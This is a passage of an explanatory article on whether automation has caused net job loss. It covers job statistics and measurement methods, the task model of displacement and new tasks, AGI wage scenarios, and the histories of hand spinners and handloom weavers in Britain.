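# Has Automation Caused Net Job Loss? The Historical Record and the Evidence on AI in Manufacturing, Customer Service and Journalism

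## What net job loss means and how it is measured

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It removes some jobs, but in the past new ones have also appeared, often in trades that did not exist when the machines arrived. Economists have disagreed for two centuries about how reliably the new jobs make up for the old ones, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through factories, call centres and newsrooms has renewed the debate. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "job loss", which can describe a single trade, a firm, a town or a whole country, over a month or a century.

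### An old fear

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, trace the fear of machines back to the 1760s. In 1767 the economist James Steuart objected to machinery only where it might put a man out of work who had no other way to earn a living. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wished never to see sawmills. After the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816, David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that workers displaced by machines would find equally good jobs. He did so in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). In his example, a capitalist pays workers £13,000 a year to produce goods worth £15,000. One year half of them build a machine instead, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. The capitalist consumes his usual £2,000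 of goods as profit, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. He is no poorer, but he can no longer pay most of the workers. Ricardo thought cheaper goods would in time lead to new savings and hiring, and he opposed any attempt to discourage machinery. His result assumes that wages come out of a fixed fund, an idea later economists abandoned. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the mass unemployment Ricardo thought possible did not occur, although many workers in the old cottage trades suffered badly.

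John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression set in. He used it to mean unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, with people perhaps sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

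The fear returned in the United States after the Korean War, when unemployment stayed higher after each recession than it had been before. Commentary's *Automation and the State* set out the pessimists' case that output was growing by as much as 6 per cent a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", as The New York Review of Books put it. Unemployment fell from about 5.0 per cent when President Johnson signed the law to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), is best known for the line "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and it blamed the high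 unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand for goods and services.

### Gross and net

Gross job loss is the number of jobs that employers eliminate in a given group over a given period. Net job loss is that number minus the jobs employers create in the same group and period, so a negative figure means a net gain.

Suppose a delivery firm buys machines that sort parcels. Over two years it cuts all 400 of its sorting jobs and hires 100 people to drive vans and repair the machines. Cheaper delivery brings more orders to shops in the same region, and they add 300 jobs. In the rest of the country, employers cut 600 jobs and create 900, for reasons that may be unrelated to the machines.

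| Group | Jobs eliminated | Jobs created | Net job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel sorters at the firm | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| The firm | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| The region | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The country | 1,000 | 1,300 | −300 (a gain) |

A union official could quote the top row and a minister the bottom one, and both would be right. Most of the changes counted in the bottom row happened elsewhere and for other reasons, so it does not show that the machines created 300 jobs. Although the figure for the region is zero, some of the sorters may have stayed out of work while school-leavers took the van and shop jobs.

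Economies gain and lose far more jobs than any one machine could account for. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), the official US series, private employers eliminated 7,293,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026 and created 7,381,000, a net gain of 88,000. Services had a net loss of 8,000 jobs, while mining, construction and manufacturing together gained 96,000. In the third quarter of 2025, the bureau reported a net loss, with 7.6 million jobs lost and 7.5 million gained. These figures compare the size of each workplace at the start and end of the quarter. If an office replaces ten typists with ten programmers, the change does not appear in either total, and neither does any other automation that shifts work within a workplace without changing its headcount.

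The better-known monthly numbers come from two surveys. One covers about 60,000 households and counts people who are working, including farm workers and the self-employed. The other covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and counts jobs on their payrolls, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. Small monthly changes in either survey mean little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regards a monthly payroll change as statistically significant only when it reaches about 122,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and that the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October.

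### The long national record

Total employment in the United States has grown over the decades even as farm employment has fallen. In 1940, 47.5 million people were in work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1940 to date*, and 9.5 million of them, one in five, worked in farming. By 1952, the Bureau counted 60.3 million people in work, including 6.5 million in farming, about one in nine. Tractors, harvesters and fertilisers continued to reduce farm employment, and in October 2026 the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the total number of people in work at 163.6 million.

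The share of adults in work is a fairer measure than the number in work, because the population also grew. The share was 57.3 per cent of people aged 16 and over in 1952 and 59.3 per cent in October 2026. The 1940 figure, 47.6 per cent, exaggerates the rise because unemployment was still 14.6 per cent late in the Depression and the statistics then included 14- and 15-year-olds.

Farming and fishing employed 22 per cent of workers in Great Britain in 1841 and 1 per cent in England and Wales in 2011, according to the Office for National Statistics' *After 170 years of labour market change*. Manufacturing's share fell from 36 to 9 per cent over the same period, while the share in services rose from 33 to 81 per cent. Yet total employment in Great Britain grew from 6.9 million in 1841 to 18.1 million in 1911 and 29.0 million in 2011, according to census figures in Vision of Britain's *Total employed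 in all industries*. The Office for National Statistics also found that the share of women in work has risen since 1971, while the share of men in work has fallen.

Whether the figures show a net job loss depends on the period chosen. *Measures of employment and unemployment in the UK*, a table from the Chartered Institute of Housing, lists 25.2 million people in work in 1979 and 24.3 million in 1984, a net loss of about 900,000 over five years that included a deep recession. By 2024 the total had passed 33 million.

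The 1966 commission set out the arithmetic that lets employment grow while machines save labour. Unemployment falls only when

growth of output > growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − yearly fall in hours worked per person.

For the years ahead it expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, output per hour to grow by 2.8 per cent, and hours to shrink by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to hold unemployment steady. The same calculation works for a single industry. American farm output rose by 1.4 per cent a year after 1947 and output per hour by 5.7 per cent, so the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million by 1964. Total employment grew by more than a fifth over roughly the same years. The calculation shows how much output has to grow, but not whether the machines themselves cause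 that growth.

### Why the record does not settle the question

Net job loss from automation is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the United States would have been like without tractors or computers. The American population aged 16 and over grew from 105 million in 1952 to 276 million in 2026, a factor of about 2.6, while employment grew by a factor of about 2.7, so most of the added jobs reflect population growth. Without the machines, the share of people in work might have been higher, lower, or about the same with everyone poorer, and the totals are compatible with all three.

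Some of the labour that machines saved went into shorter weeks and longer holidays, which a count of jobs misses. In the industrialised West, the average worker's hours fell from roughly 2,950 a year in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to figures that Mokyr and colleagues take from the economic historian Angus Maddison. In the United States, the average fell from 2,662 hours in 1909 to 1,999 in 1964, according to the commission's table, partly because more people chose part-time work. At the 1909 average, three-quarters of the 1964 workforce could have worked the same total hours. British men worked 628 million hours a week in early 1971 and 622 million around the start of 2020, although the population had grown.

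Employment may also hold up because displaced workers accept lower wages, in which case their living standards fall. Mokyr and colleagues note that, by many estimates, wages in Britain's Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity. One estimate they cite puts real wages in the mid-1850s less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s. A long-run average combines a weaver's wages with those of grandchildren who may have gained a great deal.

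The 1966 commission acknowledged how much a national average leaves out. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year, and employers had laid off between a third and a half of them permanently or indefinitely. Unemployment ranged from 2.9 per cent in one state to 7.9 per cent in another. Coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, which ruined towns that had no other employer. The commission wrote that too many of the people who left the land "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto", and it thought racial discrimination was part of the reason.

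Past transitions may not be a guide to the next one. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced human strength and dexterity, but they could not read, compute or compare. In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that machines with those abilities would make the next transition different, though they noted that similar predictions had been wrong before.

### Difference-in-differences

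Since there is no parallel economy, economists look for the next best thing, a similar group that the machines did not reach. The usual method is difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the affected group, takes the change in the unaffected group over the same period, and subtracts the second from the first:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group).

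Imagine two towns with 50,000 jobs each. Factories in Ashby install robots and factories in Colne do not. Five years later Ashby has 50,500 jobs and Colne has 51,500. By a simple before-and-after count, Ashby gained 500 jobs. Difference-in-differences subtracts Colne's gain from Ashby's (500 − 1,500 = −1,000), so Ashby has 1,000 fewer jobs than it would have had if it had grown by as many jobs as Colne.

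The method assumes that, without robots, employment in the two towns would have changed in parallel. If Ashby's factories were already losing orders to foreign rivals and bought robots in the hope of surviving, the estimated effect of robots will include jobs lost to those rivals. Researchers test the assumption by checking whether employment in the two towns changed in parallel before the robots came. This helps, but it cannot rule out something new that affected only one town afterwards.

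A subtler problem arises when robots also affect the comparison group. Suppose both towns would have reached 51,000 jobs without robots, and robots moved 500 jobs from Ashby to Colne. The figures are the same as above, with a gap of 1,000, but the two towns together have lost no jobs. The comparison can also miss job gains. If robots make cars cheaper and people everywhere spend the savings, employment rises in both towns, and the subtraction removes that gain from the result. A well-run regional comparison can therefore establish that one place fell behind another without establishing the national total. Estimating the national effect from local figures takes further assumptions, and estimates can differ widely for that reason alone.

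### Kinds of evidence

Each way of studying automation suits a different row of the parcel table. Histories of single occupations follow one trade through its mechanisation, sometimes tracking individual people. They best show who lost out and what happened to them, but they provide little evidence about jobs created elsewhere. National accounts and census records cover the whole economy over many decades and can pick up job titles that did not exist before, but they share the long record's weakness that many things changed at once. Comparisons of regions, industries and firms, mostly by difference-in-differences, come closest to isolating the machines' effect, but they have the problem with totals just described.

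Because the history of AI is short, researchers rely more on indirect evidence. Exposure scores estimate what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, or already does for its users, but a highly exposed occupation may shrink or grow. Payroll records show each month whom employers keep and hire, and can separate young workers from older ones, though interest rates and the wider economy also affect hiring. In a workplace trial, an employer gives an AI tool to some staff and not to others. If the tool is assigned at random, the trial measures its effect on their output very well, but it usually ends before the employer has decided how many staff to keep. Company reports give the plainest numbers, but these are usually gross losses at one firm, and managers may prefer to credit new technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

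Interpreting these results requires an explanation of why a machine that removes work in one place would create it in another. Many economists now start their explanation with tasks, the separate pieces of work within a job that a person or a machine can do.

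## The task model: how automation removes work and how new work replaces it

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them before it takes over a whole job. Making and selling a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, dyeing it and keeping the accounts. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) models production as a list of such tasks, building on earlier work by Joseph Zeira and others. Older textbook models leave out tasks and treat technology as making workers or machines better at everything they already do, which is a poor description of a robot that takes over a welder's work.

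### Tasks from N−1 to N

In the task model, all the tasks in an economy lie on a line from N−1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows towards N. The line's length is always one, so the length of any stretch is its share of all tasks. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks above it.

Automation raises I, the point on the line up to which machines can do the tasks. New tasks raise N, the top of the line. When a new task such as app development is added at the top, the oldest task, which machines already do, drops off the bottom. Acemoglu and Restrepo kept the line's length fixed for simplicity and report that little changes if the old tasks stay.

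The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers as pay. In the simplest case,

labour share = N − I,

which is the stretch of the line that people still do. Three assumptions lie behind this. Each task takes the same slice of total spending however cheap it becomes, firms save money by using machines wherever machines can do the work, and firms adopt new tasks as soon as they appear. The general formula relaxes the first assumption:

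labour share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((R / A_K) / (W / A_L))^(1 − σ)].

Here Γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. W is the wage and R is the cost of renting a machine. A_L and A_K measure the general productivity of labour and of machines, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ equals 1, the last term equals 1 and the labour share is Γ, or N − I.

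Acemoglu and Restrepo use a σ of 0.8, so prices have a small effect on the labour share. Suppose Γ is 0.55 and the two productivity-adjusted prices start out equal. If the wage then rises by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, the labour share goes from 55 per cent to about 55.5 per cent. A shift of several points requires a change in how tasks are divided between people and machines. Whatever the value of σ, automation lowers the labour share of the industry that automates, and new tasks for people raise it.

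### A worked example

Let N be 1 and I be 0.40, so people do 60 per cent of the tasks. If the economy's output is worth 100, the wage bill (everything employers pay for labour) is 60.

Engineers now find a way to mechanise another twentieth of the tasks, so I rises to 0.45 and the labour share falls to 0.55. If output stayed at 100, the wage bill would fall to 55. This fall in the demand for labour, caused by machines taking over people's tasks, is called the displacement effect.

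Output rises above 100 because firms buy the machines only if they are cheaper, and lower costs allow the economy to produce more. The extra output needs more of the work that people still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. To bring the wage bill back to 60, output has to reach 60 ÷ 0.55, or about 109.1, a rise of 9.1 per cent. If output rises by only 4 per cent, the wage bill is 57.2 and workers earn less in total than before. If it rises by 15 per cent, the wage bill is about 63.3 and workers earn more in total, although their share of output has shrunk.

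Now suppose that new tasks appear and N rises to 1.05. The line runs from 0.05 to 1.05, machines do the tasks from 0.05 to 0.45, and people do the rest, which is 0.60 again. This is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour that comes from new tasks people do better or more cheaply than machines. If output had already reached 109.1, the wage bill would now be 65.5. These new tasks also raise output, because people are doing work they are comparatively good at, so in the model they always raise the demand for labour. New tasks that suit machines better, such as automated detection, do not have this effect.

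The smaller the labour share, the more output must rise to make up for displacement. Offsetting a fall in the share from 0.60 to 0.55 takes a 9.1 per cent rise in output, while offsetting a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 takes a 33 per cent rise, although machines have taken over the same number of tasks in each case.

Much technical progress involves no displacement. When a mill replaces an old power loom with a faster one, a machine still does the weaving. Costs fall but no task moves from workers to machines, so only the productivity effect and a small effect of relative prices remain. Counting every new machine as automation therefore overstates the threat to workers.

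### So-so automation

The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. In the simplest version of the model, output grows by a factor of roughly (cost by hand ÷ cost by machine)^s, where s is the share of tasks that machines take over. If the machines in the example do the work at half the cost of people, output grows by a factor of 2^0.05, or about 1.035, which is a rise of 3.5 per cent. The table applies the formula to other costs.

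| Cost by machine, as a share of the cost by hand | Rise in output | Wage bill afterwards (60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 55.3 |
| 50% | 3.5% | 56.9 |
| 17.5% | 9.1% | 60.0 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 61.7 |

A machine that is 10 per cent cheaper than a person displaces as much labour as one that is 90 per cent cheaper, but it creates almost no new demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little "so-so technologies" and consider them a greater threat to employment and wages than brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human representatives and has a reputation for poor quality. They relied on that reputation and did not measure the savings, and they were writing in 2019, when callers mostly reached phone menus. They expected several uses of AI to be so-so technologies too, where firms applied it to tasks that machines still did badly.

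The World Economic Forum (2020) published a similar account of supermarket self-checkout. The shop pays fewer cashiers, but the scanning takes as much effort as before, and customers now do it without pay. Acemoglu said in that account, "Nobody's enthusiastic about going one-by-one through their items".

Since the saving depends on the wage as well as the machine, the same technology can help workers in one country and hurt them in another. Where labour is scarce and expensive, a robot saves a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest, but do not test, that this may be why automation appears to have done less harm to workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing fast, than in the United States.

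The figures in the table hold the number of workers and the stock of machines fixed, which accounts for much of the harm they show. Cheaper production makes investment more profitable, so firms build more machines, which raise output and the value of the work that only people can do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider the opposite extreme, in which the stock of machines adjusts at once. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), they prove for their own version of the task model that each further step of automation then raises wages until the last task is automated. So-so automation is therefore most harmful in the years before investment catches up.

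### The wage bill and the number of jobs

The model gives a wage bill, which is employment multiplied by average pay. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who earn £30,000 each, and automation cuts its £30 million wage bill by a twelfth, as in the fall from 60 to 55. Employers could keep everybody at £27,500, with no net job loss, or keep pay at £30,000 and employ about 917 people. Acemoglu and Restrepo say that the split between lower pay and fewer jobs depends on how readily people work for less and on imperfections in the labour market, neither of which they model in the 2019 paper. Minimum wages and union agreements push the adjustment towards job losses, while more of it comes through lower earnings where employers can easily cut pay.

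The wage bill and the number of jobs can move in opposite directions. If a bank replaces 100 clerks on £25,000 with 40 engineers on £70,000, its wage bill rises from £2.5 million to £2.8 million but it has 60 fewer employees. A wage bill can also fall without any net job loss.

### How much more people buy

The economist James Bessen analyses the productivity effect through customer demand. Whether customers buy a single industry's extra output depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

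A factory's employment is the number of units it sells times the labour needed for each. If mechanisation cuts the labour per unit by 20 per cent, the price also falls by 20 per cent, and demand has a constant price elasticity ε (epsilon), employment becomes 0.8^(1 − ε) times its old level.

- If ε is 1.5, sales rise by about 40 per cent and employment by about 12 per cent.
- If ε is 1, sales rise by 25 per cent, which exactly uses up the labour saved.
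- If ε is 0.5, sales rise by about 12 per cent and employment falls by about 11 per cent.

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) applied this reasoning to two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Manufacturing jobs grew alongside productivity for a century or more before they began to fall, and he attributes the reversal to a change in demand. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy things they had gone without. Once they had enough, further price cuts increased sales only a little, so saving labour reduced employment. He found that a simple model of this change in demand could account for the rise and fall of jobs in all three industries. The effect of the same kind of machine on employment can therefore turn from positive to negative as an industry matures.

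Bessen's case is strongest where firms pass on their labour savings in full through lower prices. If labour makes up only half of the factory's costs, a 20 per cent saving in labour lowers the price by 10 per cent, and with an elasticity of 1.5 employment falls by about 6 per cent. The elasticity would have to be above about 2.1 to prevent job losses. A firm with few competitors may not lower its price at all, in which case it sells no more than before and needs a fifth fewer workers.

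The change in one industry's jobs also does not show the change in national employment. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more units but spend about 11 per cent less on them in total, and they can spend the difference on something else. If other industries pay the same wages and pass on the same fraction of their revenue to workers, they hire as many people as the factory lets go. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend more on the factory's goods and less on those of other industries, so under the same assumptions the factory gains as many jobs as the other industries lose. National employment is unchanged in both cases, and people have more goods.

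Industries differ in the share of value added that goes to workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo include a composition effect in their model. When spending moves to an industry where workers receive a larger share, demand for labour rises across the economy. Their main illustration is the mechanisation of American farming, then a third of the economy. Workers' share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent in the decades after 1850 as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters took over manual work. Workers' share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, which they take as a sign of new factory and clerical tasks. At those later shares, moving $100 of value added from farms to industry raised the wage bill by $38.

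Industries that grow in this way may hire people for work that already exists. New firms can do the same, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) points out, so new tasks are only one source of new jobs. But in the task model, only new tasks restore the labour share within an industry after automation has lowered it. Whether workers can keep their share of a growing economy therefore depends on whether new tasks keep appearing.

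### Reasons to expect more new tasks

An earlier paper, *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), gives a reason why new tasks might appear without anyone planning them. It assumes that inventors choose what to work on according to profit. When machines take over many tasks, the displaced workers compete for the tasks that remain, and labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes it less profitable to invent machines that replace workers and more profitable to invent tasks that employ them. Research then shifts towards new tasks until the two kinds of invention advance at the same pace.

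The mechanism starts to work only once labour has become cheaper, so it is compatible with long periods of poor pay, such as the decades in the Industrial Revolution when British wages lagged behind output. It can also fail. In the same model, firms end up automating every task if machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, and cheap labour then does little to discourage automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States also show no sign of a quick correction, since new tasks kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but fell behind over the next thirty years.

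Their second reason is comparative advantage. In 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace more and more workers and doubted that new industries could "employ everybody who wants a job". Acemoglu and Restrepo reply in *The race between machines and humans* that new, more complex tasks kept appearing as machines took over old ones, and that people have been better than machines at the new tasks. A person can learn a trade that did not exist when they left school. This argument will hold in future only if people stay better at new tasks for long enough to earn a living from them.

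### The horses

In 1983 Leontief compared workers with horses, which had also stayed in use for a long time as technology changed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in a passage reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, write that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. Then engines spread to city streets and farms, and the trend quickly reversed.

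Until then, each invention had taken over one of the things horses did, and a growing economy had found more for them to do elsewhere, but the engine could do nearly all of their work. The number of horses had risen for sixty years, but this was not a sign of what was coming, because the growth depended on machines still being unable to do some kinds of hauling.

The comparison has a weakness, since horses could do only a narrow, fixed range of work, whereas people have moved from fields to factories to offices. This adaptability protects workers as long as machines can also do only a narrow range of tasks, but it protects them much less if a machine can learn a new task as fast as a person can. Several economists have modeled that situation, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task that people can.

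### Machines that can do the new tasks

Korinek and Suh agree that innovation creates new tasks in the everyday sense, but they argue that each one is a new combination of much smaller, older tasks, which they call atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new in the early 2020s. But people had long been deciding what they wanted, writing requests, reading and judging the results, and choosing whether to try again. If a machine can do each of these smaller tasks, it can do the new job as soon as the job appears.

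In Korinek and Suh's model, atomistic tasks differ in complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises steadily, much as computing power has. The effect on workers depends largely on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, which they think is possible because the human brain has finite computing capacity. Without a limit, some tasks always remain for people alone. With one, automation eventually reaches it and no such tasks remain, unless society reserves some work, such as that of priests and judges, for people.

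Automation can lower wages well before machines do every task. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left, and at some point labour stops being scarce. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is machine capacity and L is labour. With ten units of machine capacity to one of labour, the threshold is ten-elevenths, or about 91 per cent. From that point, a worker earns only what a unit of machine capacity earns. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. At the three-quarter mark, pay would have risen without a break, so the record up to then would not show that a fall was coming.

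More machines raise the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if some tasks always remain for people, wages grow indefinitely as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. These percentages depend on the assumed rates of saving and return.

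They simulated four cases, two of them based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
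| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go early, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

Under Korinek and Suh's formulas and starting values, a collapse leaves the wage at a little over a third of its initial level. Nobody loses a job in any of the four scenarios, because the model has a fixed supply of labour and wages adjust until firms employ all of it. If wages could not fall that far, the same forces would cause unemployment.

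Two extensions of the model affect wages in opposite ways. If production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment runs into a limit. Wages then peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual case, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If machines take over research as well as production, technology improves faster, which raises the return to labour along with the returns to other inputs.

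### Work that is left over, and what it pays

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a co-author of the 2019 model, examines the case where machines can do the new tasks too. He assumes that AI can do all useful work given enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance, hospitality and customer support, does not. In the long run in his model, computers do at least part of all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, because the computing power needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

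This outcome seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage in trade between countries. Even a country that is worse at everything gains by specialising in what it is least bad at, so people should always have work that someone will pay for, however good machines become. Restrepo replies that Ricardo's result does not require both sides to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods, and its costs set their prices. Likewise, people in his model still find work, but they can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

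Output meanwhile grows in line with computing power, so labour's share of it shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day reach 10^54. On his figures, they now perform about 10^21. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform nearly 10^26, tens of thousands of times as many as today's computers. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, the economy is still far from his end point. AI that does a job with far less computation would bring it closer.

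Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before, they would produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so those workers must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much where they are. The proof covers workers as a group, so people whose skills are no longer scarce can still lose a great deal. It also assumes competitive markets, and that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or minerals, workers there would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and the proof would no longer hold.

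Restrepo seems to disagree with Korinek and Suh about whether wages fall because they measure from different starting points. In Restrepo's proof, computers do no work in the economy before AGI, and his model contains no other machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after a collapse equals what people would earn with no automation at all. Today's workers earn far more than that because machines already do so much and the remaining work is scarce, and nothing in either model ensures that this premium will last.

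The effect on workers also depends on what limits the pace of automation. Restrepo finds that if the bottleneck is computing power, total wages rise throughout the transition, and workers move gradually out of tasks as machines take them over. If computing power is plentiful and the bottleneck is inventing the software, each breakthrough can abruptly end human work on a task, and total wages may fall suddenly before they recover.

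The assumption about new tasks also largely determines the result in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). In its simulations, the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear, or about 60 per cent if new tasks fully balance automation. Because the modeller chooses the strength of reinstatement, evidence for any particular value has to come from cases where machines took over real work. The most detailed records of such cases cover single trades.

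## Studies of single occupations: spinners, weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers

Handloom weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers are the trades mentioned most often in discussions of AI. In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), the economic historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider added an earlier and larger case, the women and children who spun yarn by hand in Britain until factories took over the work.

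### Hand spinners

In the mid-eighteenth century, British yarn came from spinning wheels in cottages. Merchants delivered the wool, flax or cotton and paid by the piece for the yarn. Men did not spin, and one weaver could use the output of as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Many women spun in the months when farms had no work for them. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article, that about 700,000 people spun around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. That probably made spinning the largest source of employment outside farming. The number is uncertain. *Stranded spinsters* put it at over 500,000, while the historian Craig Muldrew has suggested 10 per cent of the English population.

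The new spinning machines ran by hand at first, then on water power and later on steam. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Cotton spinning was mechanized first, followed by wool and flax. Workers smashed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which may have been the first proposal for an automation tax. Pay fell for those who kept spinning. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, gives a rate of 4d. a day in the eastern counties, down from 7d. or 8d. forty years earlier, although the trade was also moving away from that region.

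Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider worked from more than 200 written sources. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he reported on. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about employment, and 1,563 replied. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 per cent reported only seasonal work, and 14 per cent reported none. The first two groups partly overlap. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770. None reported it in 1834, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

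These replies are local opinions, not counts of people out of work. Other things also changed in those sixty years, as the population grew quickly and farming slumped after the Napoleonic Wars. The best sign that the machines were responsible is that a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the commission had not asked about it.

The new textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider therefore estimates that about 7.5 per cent of the population had to find another kind of work. Some did, but the sources do not show how many, so the figure does not measure net job loss for the country. It is still hard to reconcile with the view, which Schneider attributes to Joel Mokyr among others, that technology has never caused large and lasting unemployment. Schneider calls the case atypical,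 because spinning employed so many people and the machines were so much more productive.

Historians disagree about why inventors mechanised spinning. Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that a long expansion of the wool trade had raised spinners' pay enough to make even crude machines worth developing. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected evidence on spinners' output and wages from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. They found that pay was low and rose little before the machines arrived. Allen criticised their work, and they defended it in *Response to Allen* (2020). In the task model, cheap labour discourages inventors from replacing workers, but if Humphries and Schneider are right, low pay did little to protect the spinners. Allen agrees with them that factory spinning created large-scale technological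 unemployment for the first time.

### Handloom weavers and the Luddites

The machines that ruined the spinners created a boom in weaving, because people wove nearly all of the cheap new yarn by hand until the 1820s. Allen gives these figures for cotton weaving in Britain, with the 1780 figure calculated from the weight of yarn.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
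|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

In 1768 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that scarcity raised weavers' earnings 93 per cent above that level from 1793 to 1817, to about a third more than a building labourer's. Weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, and by mid-century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

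Weavers lost their good pay before most of them lost their jobs, so job counts alone in 1830 would not have shown most of the harm. The trade lost about a fifth of its workers between 1820 and 1835, then two-thirds of the rest in the next ten years.

Allen argues that the handloom weavers' prosperity led to the power loom, which replaced them. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Horrocks's loom could still compete because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who worked it earned less than handloom weavers. A second machine, which stiffened the thread before weaving, also let one woman and an assistant run two looms.

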